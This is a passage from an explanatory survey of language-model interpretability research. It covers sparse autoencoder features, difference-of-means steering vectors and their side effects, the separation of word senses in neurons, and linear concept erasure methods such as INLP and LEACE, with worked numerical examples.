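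The standard for a match is also fairly loose. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so the hedged direction in the example above, 17 degrees off, would count as a match for the clean one. Two dictionaries could also contain the same mixture if the same features are correlated in both sets of texts. Some SAE features in the smaller dictionaries were plainly mixtures, such as one that covered mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. None of the three tests varied only the random seed.

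The main limit on applying these results to editing is that they come from embedding models. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, which other programs use for tasks such as search, whereas a language model uses its hidden states to predict the next word. Peng and colleagues suggest testing such hidden states as a natural next step. They also measured only which directions persist and when they are active, so it is still unknown whether changing a persistent SAE feature would change only one meaning.

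## Steering vectors made from contrasting examples

Researchers using an SAE find directions first and then work out what they mean. If they already know which property they want to change, they can instead subtract the average hidden state of texts without the property from the average hidden state of texts with it. This difference of means takes little compute, and adding it to hidden states often changes a model's writing in the intended way. But it also contains everything else that differs, on average, between the two groups of texts.

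### What the average difference contains

Suppose that each hidden state is a sum of feature directions, $h = \sum_i z_i a_i$, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes. Averaging over the positive examples replaces each $z_i$ with its average there, $\bar z_i^{+}$, and the same goes for the negative examples. Subtracting gives

$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} = \sum_i (\bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-})\,a_i$$

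So the vector is a sum of all the feature directions, each weighted by how much more active that feature is, on average, in the positive examples. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, derive the same sum for a model with random noise. They also point out that a feature with equal averages in both groups drops out, even if it varies far more in one of them. For example, if half the positive examples are very formal and half very casual, the vector may not include the formality direction.

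Take a set of polite replies and a set of rude ones. The polite replies score 0.8 higher on politeness, but they also score 0.5 higher on formality and 0.3 higher on length. Let the three directions have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. Then

$$v = 0.8\,a_{\text{polite}} + 0.5\,a_{\text{formal}} + 0.3\,a_{\text{long}}$$

The norm of $v$ is $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.25 + 0.09} \approx 0.99$, so its cosine with "polite" is 0.8/0.99, or about 0.81. Raising politeness by 1 requires adding $1.25v$, which also raises formality by 0.625 and length by 0.375. Because no two feature directions overlap here, this entanglement comes entirely from the examples and not from superposition.

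Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't help, because the gaps settle at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Pairing each polite reply with a rude one of the same formality and length removes the gaps in those two features. But people can match only the features they think of, and small gaps add up. Even with formality and length perfectly matched, 100 other features with a gap of 0.1 each would still lower the cosine with "polite" to 0.62.

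The choice of tokens also affects the steering vector. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) averages over every token of the answers, as earlier work did, so a long answer influences the average more than a short one.

### Side effects that researchers have measured

Overlapping directions are a second source of side effects, because moving a vector along one direction also moves it along the other, in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether this rule predicts what models write. They built directions for 28 scales such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, each from ten pairs of antonyms. They then prompted Gemma 3 models to choose between "kind" and "cruel" for words such as "winter", moved the word's vector towards "beautiful", and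 prompted again. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the models more likely to answer "kind".

Across all pairs of scales, the side effect grew roughly linearly with the cosine. Many pairs had a cosine below 0.05, but a large share fell between 0.1 and 0.3. In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, editing along one scale in the most closely aligned pairs shifted answers on the other by about 10 percentage points. The shifts were smaller but still clear in the models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. Because these edits changed a word's vector before the first layer, they are good evidence that a side effect can persist through the whole network, but they don't show that the same relationship holds for edits to later hidden states.

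Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, edited later hidden states using two axes from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to self-expression. Their examples were dilemmas, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, each with two opposing answers. They subtracted the hidden states for one answer from those for the other. Both answers in each pair addressed the same situation.

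Even so, in three small models, steering along one axis moved the other by 72 to 81% as much. Adding a description of the target country to the prompt lowered this to 53% in Llama, but only to 73% in Gemma and 74% in Qwen. Matching the situation evidently wasn't enough to separate the axes. This fits the derivation, since two answers to the same dilemma can differ in several values at once.

Researchers find different side effects depending on which behaviours they test. In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared five steering methods on two models. They targeted social bias, harmful answers and invented facts, then checked ten behaviours they had not targeted. Scores on reasoning and common misconceptions, which earlier studies usually checked, changed less than sycophancy and the models' tendency to describe themselves in human terms. Three of the five methods built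 their direction from a difference of means, and one of these had the largest intended effects and side effects. That method removed the direction from the hidden states at many places in the network, so the result doesn't directly apply to methods that add a vector.

### The vector that repeated "Imagine"

Cosine similarity is a poor guide when a direction acts very directly on the output. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) made a vector for explaining things by analogy, using prompts that asked for a technical explanation of a concept in half the cases and an analogy in the other half. At moderate strength, the vector worked well, and Gemma-2-9B explained how two computers open a connection by comparing it to knocking on a door. At twice that strength, the model got stuck on the word "imagine", which appeared 37 to 40 times in its output, up from at most 2.

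Analogies often begin with "Imagine", so the vector included the direction that raises that token's score. In Gemma, this component was about 10% of the vector's length, or only 1% of its squared length. It still ruined the text because it affects the choice of the next word almost directly.

Xu repaired the vector by subtracting its component along the direction of the token "imagine", and did the same for a few related words, such as "think" and "like". At the strength that had caused the breakdown, this cut repetitions of "imagine" by 92% in Gemma and 75% in Llama. At moderate strengths, the original and repaired vectors worked about equally well. At three times the moderate strength and above, models steered with the repaired vector could still get stuck repeating "Okay" or "picture" instead.

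Projection therefore works for side effects that someone has already noticed and can represent as a direction. In the politeness example, projecting out "formal" leaves 0.8 of "polite" and 0.3 of "long", and the cosine with "polite" rises from 0.81 to 0.94. The projection removes none of "polite" because the two directions are perpendicular. If their cosine were 0.6, projecting "formal" out of a pure "polite" vector would remove 36% of the intended push. Restoring it would take a vector about 1.6 times as strong, and any remaining side effects would grow by the same factor. If the "formal" direction is itself a difference of means, it may also contain some politeness, which the projection would then remove.

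Siu and colleagues tested another fix, conditional steering, which applies the vector only if the prompt's hidden state is similar enough to a reference direction. This often substantially reduced side effects while only slightly weakening the intended effect. It protects prompts unrelated to the target, but it doesn't change the vector itself, so a reply steered to be polite would still come out longer and more formal.

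### AxBench and the comparison with prompting

A user who wants an analogy can also ask for one in the prompt. AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, fine-tuning and methods that edit hidden states on the same concepts.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reuses much of this design. The concepts come from ordinary text, code and mathematics. The positive examples are a model's answers when it is also told to include the concept, and the negative examples are its answers without that added instruction. The edits are made at two layers, about one third and two thirds of the way through the network. A judge model rates the answers separately for the concept, for fluency and for whether they follow the original instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so an answer that is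 full of the concept but ignores the question scores badly.

On AxBench, prompting and fine-tuning beat every method that edited hidden states, and simple linear methods such as the difference of means beat SAEs, which take much more compute to train. The SAE result is less surprising given how answers are judged. A difference of means for politeness may also contain formality, but a judge looking for politeness has no reason to mark down an answer for also being formal, provided that it is fluent and on topic. AxBench scores therefore reflect whether a vector produces the intended concept, and they reflect whether it isolates that concept only insofar as side effects spoil the answer.

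In later work, Xu also found that asking for an analogy beat the analogy vector in all seven chat models tested. On a scale from 1 to 5, Gemma-2-9B scored 3.22 with neither, 3.94 with the vector and 4.54 with the request. Fifteen human raters, who did not know which method had produced which answer, gave the same order when they rated only analogy quality.

It is less clear which method of editing hidden states works best. The neuron combinations described earlier beat both SAE features and a difference of means, but SAEs may do better when researchers train them for this purpose, as in the dissection method below.

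Dang and colleagues found that their two cultural axes also moved together when they changed only the prompt. This suggests that the steering vectors are not the only cause of the link.

### Predicting whether a vector will work

Some concepts respond strongly to steering and others hardly at all. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to tell them apart in advance. They used 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personas, truthfulness and safety, with six models. For each set they measured how fast the model's preference moved towards the target answer as the vector grew stronger. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

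$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{+}) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})}$$

where the denominator is the total variance of the hidden states within the positive group plus that within the negative group. Its correlation with the effect of steering was 0.76, and it stayed high when they controlled for the layer or the set of questions.

To find out why, they generated artificial hidden states with a known target direction. The ratio correlated strongly with how well the difference of means recovered that direction (rank correlation 0.91), but had almost no relation to the maximum overlap between feature directions (−0.01). This suggests that weak steering results more from a badly estimated direction than from overlap between features.

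However, the artificial data did not include the problem in the politeness example. The other features had the same distribution in both groups, so they could enter the vector only by chance. When other features differ systematically between the groups, the ratio can be misleading. In the politeness example, the gaps in formality and length increase the vector's squared length from 0.64 to 0.98. If the variance stays the same, the ratio rises by about half while the cosine with "polite" falls from 1 to 0.81. A high ratio is a reason to expect a strong effect, but that effect may involve several features. Bhattarai and Alhanai also note that their results are correlations and that they did not test how steering affects free writing.

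### Why the same vector works on some inputs and not others

The ratio predicts an average over many questions. For a single input, the same vector may work early, late or never. Gao and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, the cylindrical representation hypothesis. It keeps the assumption that concepts have fixed directions, but doesn't require the directions of unrelated concepts to be perpendicular.

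For any one input, the model has a current hidden state, and we can imagine another that would lead to a fluent answer with the target concept. The difference between them is the change this input needs, and it forms the axis of the cylinder. A steering vector averaged over other inputs will usually point somewhat away from this axis, so it splits into a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. Gao and colleagues simplify the perpendicular part to a plane, with one dimension for the target concept and one for the main combined effect of all other concepts. The target concept appears at low steering strength in the sectors of the plane where it outweighs the others. In the remaining sectors, it appears only at higher strength or not at all.

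The politeness vector can show why the axis differs between inputs. Making a business letter more polite might require adding 1 unit of politeness, 0.5 of formality and 0.3 of length, and the vector's cosine with that change is 0.99. Making a text message to a friend more polite might require adding 1 unit of politeness, leaving formality unchanged and reducing length by 0.3. The cosine is then only 0.69, and much of what the vector adds is unwanted.

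The favourable sectors can't be identified from the axis alone, because they depend on which combination of features produces it. When there are more features than dimensions, different combinations can add up to the same axis, as they could in the pentagon. Two inputs that seem to need the same change can therefore respond differently to the same vector.

Gao and colleagues tested this with 100 concepts, mainly on two older chat models, Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. When they shrank the part of the vector perpendicular to each input's axis, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. The perpendicular part therefore contributes to the steering as well as to the loss of coherence, so it is not just contamination. They also compared pairs of inputs with similar axes and found no tendency for the concept to appear at similar strengths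 (correlation −0.034).

The first of these results is the stronger evidence. The hypothesis predicts the missing correlation, but a noisy measure of when the concept appears would also produce it. Gao and colleagues also drew maps of the cylinder around single inputs, using vectors optimised to produce a chosen answer. Each optimisation started from a multiple of the axis, so the importance of the axis in those maps partly results from that choice. The account is more useful for explaining failures than for preventing them, because finding the axis requires a hidden state that already expresses the concept.

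### Taking a steering vector apart

Averaging hides differences between examples. One polite reply may be formal and short and another casual and long, but the difference of means keeps only the overall gap between the positive and negative answers. Hiramatsu and colleagues work from the individual examples in a method they call steering vector dissection. For every token in the positive answers, they find the most similar hidden state among the negative answers and subtract it from the token's own. This gives thousands of small steering vectors, and they train an SAE on these instead of on ordinary hidden states.

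The SAE has only 16 features, about 4 of which are active for each difference. Its decoder has no offset and its activations cannot be negative, so it represents each difference as a sum of a few directions in positive amounts. To find out what a direction does, the researchers steer with it and have a judge model describe how the answers change. Other judges discard directions that are irrelevant, duplicated or badly described.

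One test made a steering vector from medical answers as positive examples and general answers as negative ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the method split this vector into directions for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. In another test, a vector made from unsafe and safe answers included a component for refusing requests, which worked against the rest of the vector.

To measure consistency, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered 128 answers with each direction, had a judge name the main concept that steering had added to each, and calculated how similar the names were. The new directions scored higher on average than the difference of means in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, the difference of means was already narrow and mostly produced text about cyberattacks.

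They also replaced the SAE with simpler methods. One was singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the differences as possible. The other was to pick 16 of the small steering vectors at random and apply the same filter. The table averages their scores over the settings for each kind of data:

| Method | Consistency, medical | Consistency, unsafe | Directions that passed the filter |
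|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.18 | 0.27 | no filter |
| Random differences | 0.26 | 0.35 | 13 |
| SAE | 0.38 | 0.43 | 36 |
| SVD | 0.43 | 0.40 | 29 |

Part of the gain over the difference of means thus comes from the filter, which selects for consistent directions whichever method produces them. SVD does about as well as the SAE, although its directions for the unsafe data were less related to unsafe content. The SAE has a clearer advantage for finer distinctions. In one setting with 128 features, 33 of the SAE's directions passed the filter and consistency rose to 0.56, while SVD produced only 11 directions and its consistency did not rise.

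A direction can also score well for consistency without isolating one concept, because it may add the same two things every time. One direction that passed the filter made Llama use the word "patients" frequently, which is consistent but hardly amounts to a medical concept. The evaluation relies on judge models at nearly every stage, with no human labels to check them against.

No method of this kind can recover a distinction that the examples don't contain. If formality and politeness vary independently from one pair of replies to the next, a sparse autoencoder has some chance of finding a direction for each. But if every polite reply is also more formal by the same proportion, one combined direction describes the data perfectly, and separating the two would require different examples.

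### Whether linked concepts should come apart

Some of the overlap between concepts may be worth keeping. Kozlowski and colleagues compared their 28 scales with ratings by 1,750 people and found that scales with similar directions in the model also tended to have similar ratings (a correlation of 0.76). For example, people who rate a thing as soft also tend to rate it as kind. The overlap between these directions therefore reflects how people use the words, not an accident of packing too many features into too few dimensions, and it may help a model generalise from one concept to a related one.

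Kozlowski and colleagues tried to force the concepts apart with whitening, which rescales the whole space so that its main directions of variation no longer vary together. Other researchers had proposed whitening as a way to reduce side effects, but it lowered the match between the model's readings and the human ratings by about 20%.

This is a good argument against changing the space in which a model represents its concepts, but a weaker one against clean edits, because someone can change only the steering vector. If "beautiful" and "kind" have a cosine of 0.3, projecting "kind" out of the "beautiful" vector reduces the intended push by just 9%. The model may still write about the beautiful thing as if it were kind, since later layers can infer one from the other. That would be an ordinary association, like those people make, and whether to suppress it depends on the purpose of the edit.

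An association also differs from an entailment, such as the one from a city's country to its continent. A polite reply, for example, need not be formal. The two cultural axes are also loosely linked. Dang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.474 between them across countries, so one axis accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other. Many countries score high on one axis but not the other, and a model meant to reflect their values must be able to score the same way.

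In principle, two entangled vectors can together shift one axis alone, because one can cancel the other's side effect. If each moves the other's axis by 77% as much as its own, and the effects add, then combining 2.5 units of one vector with −1.9 units of the other shifts the first vector's axis by about one unit and leaves the second's unchanged. But Dang and colleagues found that increasing the strength of their vectors beyond 0.5 to 0.6 had no further effect, so opposing shifts this large may not be possible.

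## Two senses of one word, as in "bank"

A neuron that is active for both lenders and riversides may be responding to the word "bank", whichever meaning it has in the sentence. Someone who compares only the meanings could wrongly conclude that the neuron is polysemantic.

The senses of an ambiguous word start out mixed, because "bank" has the same starting vector in every sentence. Older systems had only such fixed vectors, and Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what they contain. Under a simplified model of how people produce text, they proved that

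$$v_{\text{bank}} \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{\text{lender}} + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{\text{riverside}}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ count how often each sense occurs, and the vectors on the right are the ones the senses would have if each had its own spelling. If 90% of uses are financial, the riverside sense gets a weight of only 0.1. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words. With up to 1,000 pairs, the predicted vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 with the actual ones in one common type of word vector.

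### Same word or same meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap in neuron activity comes from the word and how much from its meaning. They compared pairs of sentences in four conditions:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both lenders | "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside |
| Different word | "bank" and "lender" | "bank" the lender and "carrot" |

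The sentences came from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labelled the sense of each word. For 407 nouns and verbs, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated the cosine similarity between the neurons' outputs at the two words. (The synonym condition covered only 251 of them.) They then computed the lexical contribution ratio:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{word only}} - M_{\text{meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

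Each $M$ is the average similarity when the pair shares the word, the meaning, both or neither. Suppose these averages are 0.5 for the word only, 0.3 for the meaning only, 0.6 for both and 0.2 for neither. The ratio is then 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Sharing the word adds 0.3 to the similarity and sharing the meaning adds 0.1, so the word accounts for three quarters of the 0.4 increase. In general, if the two contributions add up, the word's share is $(1+R_{\text{lex}})/2$. A ratio of 0 therefore means that the word and the meaning contribute equally, not that the word has no effect.

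In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest, the average overlap was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. The ratio generally fell with depth. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last, which lowered the word's share from about 87% to 65%. In LLaMA-2-13B the ratio fell from 0.911 to 0.261.

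The ordering also held on Wikipedia text, but the comparison is biased towards word identity, because two occurrences of "bank" are exactly the same token, while synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. The starting vectors alone give ratios between 0.71 and 0.89. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the network amplifies word identity, because GPT-2's first layer slightly exceeds its starting value of 0.713. But every later layer is below that value, so the network seems more likely to be gradually weakening a signal present from the start.

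GPT-2 also reads from left to right, so in "The bank was steep" it processes "bank" before any word that indicates its sense. BERT, which reads in both directions, had a lower ratio of 0.209. Left-to-right reading probably explains only a little of the overlap, since the ratio had no significant correlation with the word's position.

### Sense-selective and sense-blind neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa scored each neuron by dividing the difference between its average outputs for the two senses by the spread within each sense. They called a neuron sense-selective if it scored above 2, and sense-blind if it scored below 0.5 and was fairly active. In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of neurons in any layer were sense-selective, and some of these may have scored above 2 by chance. If outputs are normally distributed, about 1.3% of neurons would do so by chance with five sentences per sense, the minimum in the study,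 but only 0.03% would with ten, which is close to the study's average.

Without using sense labels, they also picked out neurons that responded reliably to one word and not to others. About two thirds of these were sense-blind, and only 0.1% were sense-selective.

It is less clear how little information about meaning the sense-blind neurons carry. Linear probes identified the sense with 91.1% accuracy from sense-selective neurons and 41.9% from sense-blind ones, where guessing would give 50%. A score below 50% can arise when researchers pick neurons with equal average activations for each sense, then test them on the same sentences they used to pick them. Reusing sentences this way would also inflate the 91.1%. In another test, on 20 ambiguous words, accuracy was 83.6% with sense-blind neurons, 88.3% with all neurons and 89.8% with the most selective quarter. Unless one sense was far more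 common than the others in those texts, sense-blind neurons together carry a good deal of information about the sense, even if each carries little.

To test whether the neurons affect the model's predictions, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the outputs of 142 GPT-2 neurons at a time with their averages. They did this for 53 words and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when a model predicts a text less well:

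| Neurons replaced | Change on sense A texts | Change on sense B texts |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The neurons for sense B had a clear and well-targeted effect. The evidence for sense A is weak, because random neurons changed perplexity on the same texts slightly more than the sense A neurons did, though in the opposite direction. Ait Hou and Hwa report that sense-selective neurons were 6.6 times as specific as sense-blind ones, but that figure averages over both senses, and most of it comes from sense B.

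A second measure showed a similar pattern. The intact model favoured words that fit the correct sense 73% of the time. Replacing sense-selective neurons lowered this rate by 8 percentage points, while replacing sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1. In models of up to 345 million parameters, replacing sense-selective neurons changed the output 3 to 5 times as much as replacing the other groups, but in models of 12 to 13 billion parameters it changed the output only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

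### Removing the word form

Word form might also occupy a small subspace that researchers could remove. For 62 words, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average neuron outputs for synonyms from those for the word itself, then found the main directions of these differences. Removing 20 directions from GPT-2's 3,072 dimensions narrowed the gap between same-word and same-meaning similarity from 0.119 to 0.047, or by about 60%. In Pythia-1B, the gap fell from 0.097 to 0.033, or by about 66%. Ait Hou and Hwa say the gap fell by 37 to 51%, but those figures are the fall in $R_{\text{lex}}$. Removing 50 directions reversed the gap.

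This is good evidence that much of the difference between a word and its synonyms lies in a small subspace, but it doesn't show that removing that subspace separates senses. The subspace consists of differences between synonyms, so removing it should make synonyms look more alike. But Ait Hou and Hwa report that in GPT-2, synonym similarity falls by 0.054 and same-word similarity rises by 0.019. Those changes would widen the gap between the two, yet the reported gap narrows. The figures fit only if both signs are reversed, in which case about three quarters of the narrowing comes from synonyms becoming more similar. Same-word similarity would fall by only 0.019, so the two senses of "bank" would hardly have moved apart.

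The most practical test used ROME, a method that edits a model's MLP weights to change what it predicts about a subject. Ait Hou and Hwa changed the prediction for one sense and measured the damage to the other. Selectivity was 0.519 when they edited all neurons, 0.540 when they edited only sense-selective ones, and 0.512 when they edited only sense-blind ones. The improvement from 0.519 to 0.540 is statistically significant (p = 0.002) but small, and even in the best layer the gain was only 0.046. Restricting an edit to sense-selective neurons is therefore far from enough to confine its effects to one sense.

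### Whether SAE features separate senses

An SAE could in principle learn one feature for each sense. Ait Hou and Hwa found that in public SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18 to 36% of the features active on ambiguous words were sense-blind, meaning they did not distinguish between a word's senses. The percentage depended on the model and layer. A GPT-2 SAE with 128,000 features did no better overall than one with 32,000. The larger SAE had a higher share of sense-blind features in layer 8 (22.4% versus 17.7%) and a lower share in layer 11 (25.9% versus 28.9%).

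Larger dictionaries did help in PS-Eval, a test that Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. It has 1,112 pairs of short texts that share a word, such as "space" between teeth and "space" where astronauts walk. In half the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both texts. An SAE gets a pair right if its most active feature on the word is the same when the meanings match and different when they don't. Accuracy rose with dictionary size until the dictionary had about 64 times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions, then levelled off.

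The two results conflict less than they seem to. GPT-2's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so the dictionaries Ait Hou and Hwa compared are about 42 and 167 times that size. Most of that range lies beyond the point where PS-Eval scores stopped improving. PS-Eval also uses only the strongest feature, which can differ between two senses even if several weaker ones stay the same.

"Sense-blind" is also a broad label. One GPT-2 SAE feature was sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say it encodes word form, but a feature that responds to so many words can't identify any one of them. A feature for nouns would also be active on both senses of "bank" without blending them. So the 18 to 36% figure probably overstates how many features blend two senses.

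Some features clearly combine two senses of one word. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that covered both baked cookies and browser cookies. To discourage such blends, Levinson trained a small second SAE on the first SAE's feature directions, and penalised the first for directions that the second could easily rebuild from a few shared parts. With this penalty, an SAE with the same dictionary size learned one feature for baked cookies and two for browser cookies. It also learned a separate feature for "Flash" as the Adobe software.

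The average improvement was modest. In GPT-2 large, a score for how well descriptions fit the features rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 51.6% of features scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE. Levinson also chose the examples from features that already looked likely to have split, so the examples don't show how often the penalty separates senses.

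### Which layers and components separate senses

In PS-Eval, SAEs became better at giving a word's different meanings different features from about the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) found that the hidden states themselves were furthest apart for different senses in the middle layers, then moved partly back together. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance for words with unrelated senses was 0.38 in early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in late ones. Yet the next-word predictions differed most at the end.

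Scott and colleagues also swapped the word's entire hidden state between two contexts. After a swap in the late layers, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those from the other context. A late swap is almost certain to work, because few layers remain to change the result, and it transfers everything else in the hidden state along with the sense. But it does show that late hidden states with similar directions can lead to very different predictions. Cosine similarity, the main measure Ait Hou and Hwa used on neuron outputs, may therefore understate how well a model distinguishes senses.

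Minegishi and colleagues found that, within a single layer, SAEs trained on the attention output used different features for different meanings more often than SAEs trained on the MLP output or the hidden state, but were worse at using the same feature for the same meaning. An SAE with random activations also gets a top score for separating different meanings, so the first result alone is weak evidence that attention separates senses.

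The architecture gives a better reason to expect attention to matter, since only attention can bring in the context. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested this by disabling attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, that connected an ambiguous word to its clue, such as "lamb" to "marinated" or "friendly". They then checked how well distances between hidden states still predicted people's ratings of how related two uses are. In Pythia-14M, disabling these heads lowered performance, measured as a percentage of the original, by about 21 points more than disabling other heads in the same layer. In Pythia-410M, the difference was under 1 point on average, and there was none in the best layer. Larger models probably have several heads that can do the same job.

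Where a model separates a word's senses can also depend on the sentence. *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2024) found that BERT's attention output separated senses more than the layer's final output did in short sentences where the ambiguous word came second. This did not hold in longer sentences where the word's position varied.

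### Whether responding to word form is a flaw

Models need to represent a word's form to spell it, find a rhyme for it or repeat a sentence exactly. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that some attention heads copy exact tokens while others copy meanings. When they disabled 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B, the model paraphrased a sentence it had previously repeated word for word. Disabling the meaning-copying heads harmed translation but left exact copying intact.

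The weights of these heads can also help separate form from meaning in a hidden state. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), Feucht, Wallace and Bau transformed hidden states with the weights of the meaning-copying heads before doing word arithmetic. "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" then led to "Beijing", and accuracy on such analogies reached 80%, compared with 47% for untransformed hidden states. The weights of the token-copying heads worked better for changes in form, such as "code" to "coding". Neither study tested whether these transformations separate the senses of an ambiguous word.

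A neuron for the word "bank" is therefore a legitimate part of the model. Ait Hou and Hwa accept this and argue only that such neurons should not count as evidence of superposition. That claim is sound, but the correction they propose is modest. It reclassifies 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in GPT-2's layer 6, and 10.4% on average across layers, which they consider a conservative estimate.

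A legitimate neuron for "bank" can still be a poor place to edit, because silencing it affects both the financial and riverside senses, just as silencing the "John" neuron affects both a program and a Gospel. Changing only the financial sense requires acting on what differs between the two uses, after attention has brought in the context. Removing the word form instead could impair the model's ability to spell or repeat "bank" without making the two senses easier to edit separately.

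## Singular and plural subjects

Editing one sense of "bank" is hard partly because a model's output is only indirect evidence of which sense it used. Grammatical number is an easier target because an English noun is usually either singular or plural, and the verb form the model predicts shows which it used. After "the men in the park", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If one direction can control any single meaning, it should be able to control number. Researchers have switched the model's preferred verb form in most test sentences, but the directions that work differ between nouns and verbs, and an edit in the wrong layer has no effect.

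### Erasing number one probe at a time

Researchers can test whether a model uses grammatical number by erasing it and checking whether subject-verb agreement fails, but removing a single direction may leave some of the information behind. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Researchers using this method train a linear probe for the property, subtract each vector's component along the probe's direction, and train a new probe on what is left, repeating until no linear probe does better than guessing. In a test on gender in word vectors, 35 rounds lowered a linear probe's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%.

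The many rounds may result from how a probe chooses its direction, rather than from the property filling dozens of directions. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, and plural states lie on average one unit further along the first than singular states do. The difference between the averages is then $\delta = (1, 0)$. Both coordinates also vary for other reasons, by equal amounts and with a correlation of 0.75. The best probe uses the second coordinate to cancel some of this variation in the first, so it points along (0.8, −0.6). Removing that direction leaves a difference of (0.36, 0.48) between the averages, with a length of 0.6, which the next probe can use. Removing $\delta$ instead would leave no difference between the averages.

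*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this shortcut on gender in word vectors. One projection along the difference of means blocked linear probes from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also disturbed other words less, leaving randomly chosen words with more of their original nearest neighbours.

### When one direction is enough

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives the exact condition for successful erasure. Every class has the same average hidden state if and only if no linear predictor $w \cdot h + b$ can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess under any loss that is convex in the prediction. These losses include the usual ones for training probes.

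Half of the proof shows that if singular and plural states have the same average, a linear predictor can do no better than one fixed guess for both. The average of a convex loss over a class is never lower than the loss at the class's average prediction. For a linear predictor, that average prediction is the prediction for the average state, which is the same for both classes.

A two-valued property has only two averages, and they differ by a single vector $\delta$. One direction is therefore enough. Many edits would make the averages equal, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by the mean squared change. For a two-valued property, its general formula reduces to

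$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the hidden states and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The edit moves every state along $\delta$, the storage direction, but a different vector, the probe $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, determines how far.

In the example, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with $\mu_1 + 0.75\,(h_2 - \mu_2)$, its best linear prediction from the second coordinate. Projecting out $\delta$ would set the first coordinate to zero and lose whatever else it had in common with the second. The two methods agree when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance and zero mean. *MidSteer* (2026) proves this for the removal of steering vectors.

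The gap between the number of dimensions LEACE and INLP remove is larger for properties with more values. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from the hidden states of BERT, a model that fills in masked words. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear probe could still predict part of speech better than guessing.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Singular and plural states can differ along a single line even when their averages match, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples by class in that case. Suppose every singular state has a reading of 0, while two thirds of plural states have a reading of −1 and the rest have a reading of 2. Both averages are 0, so ordinary training would not learn to use the reading. Yet a cut-off at −0.5 would classify five out of six states correctly if the two classes were equally common.

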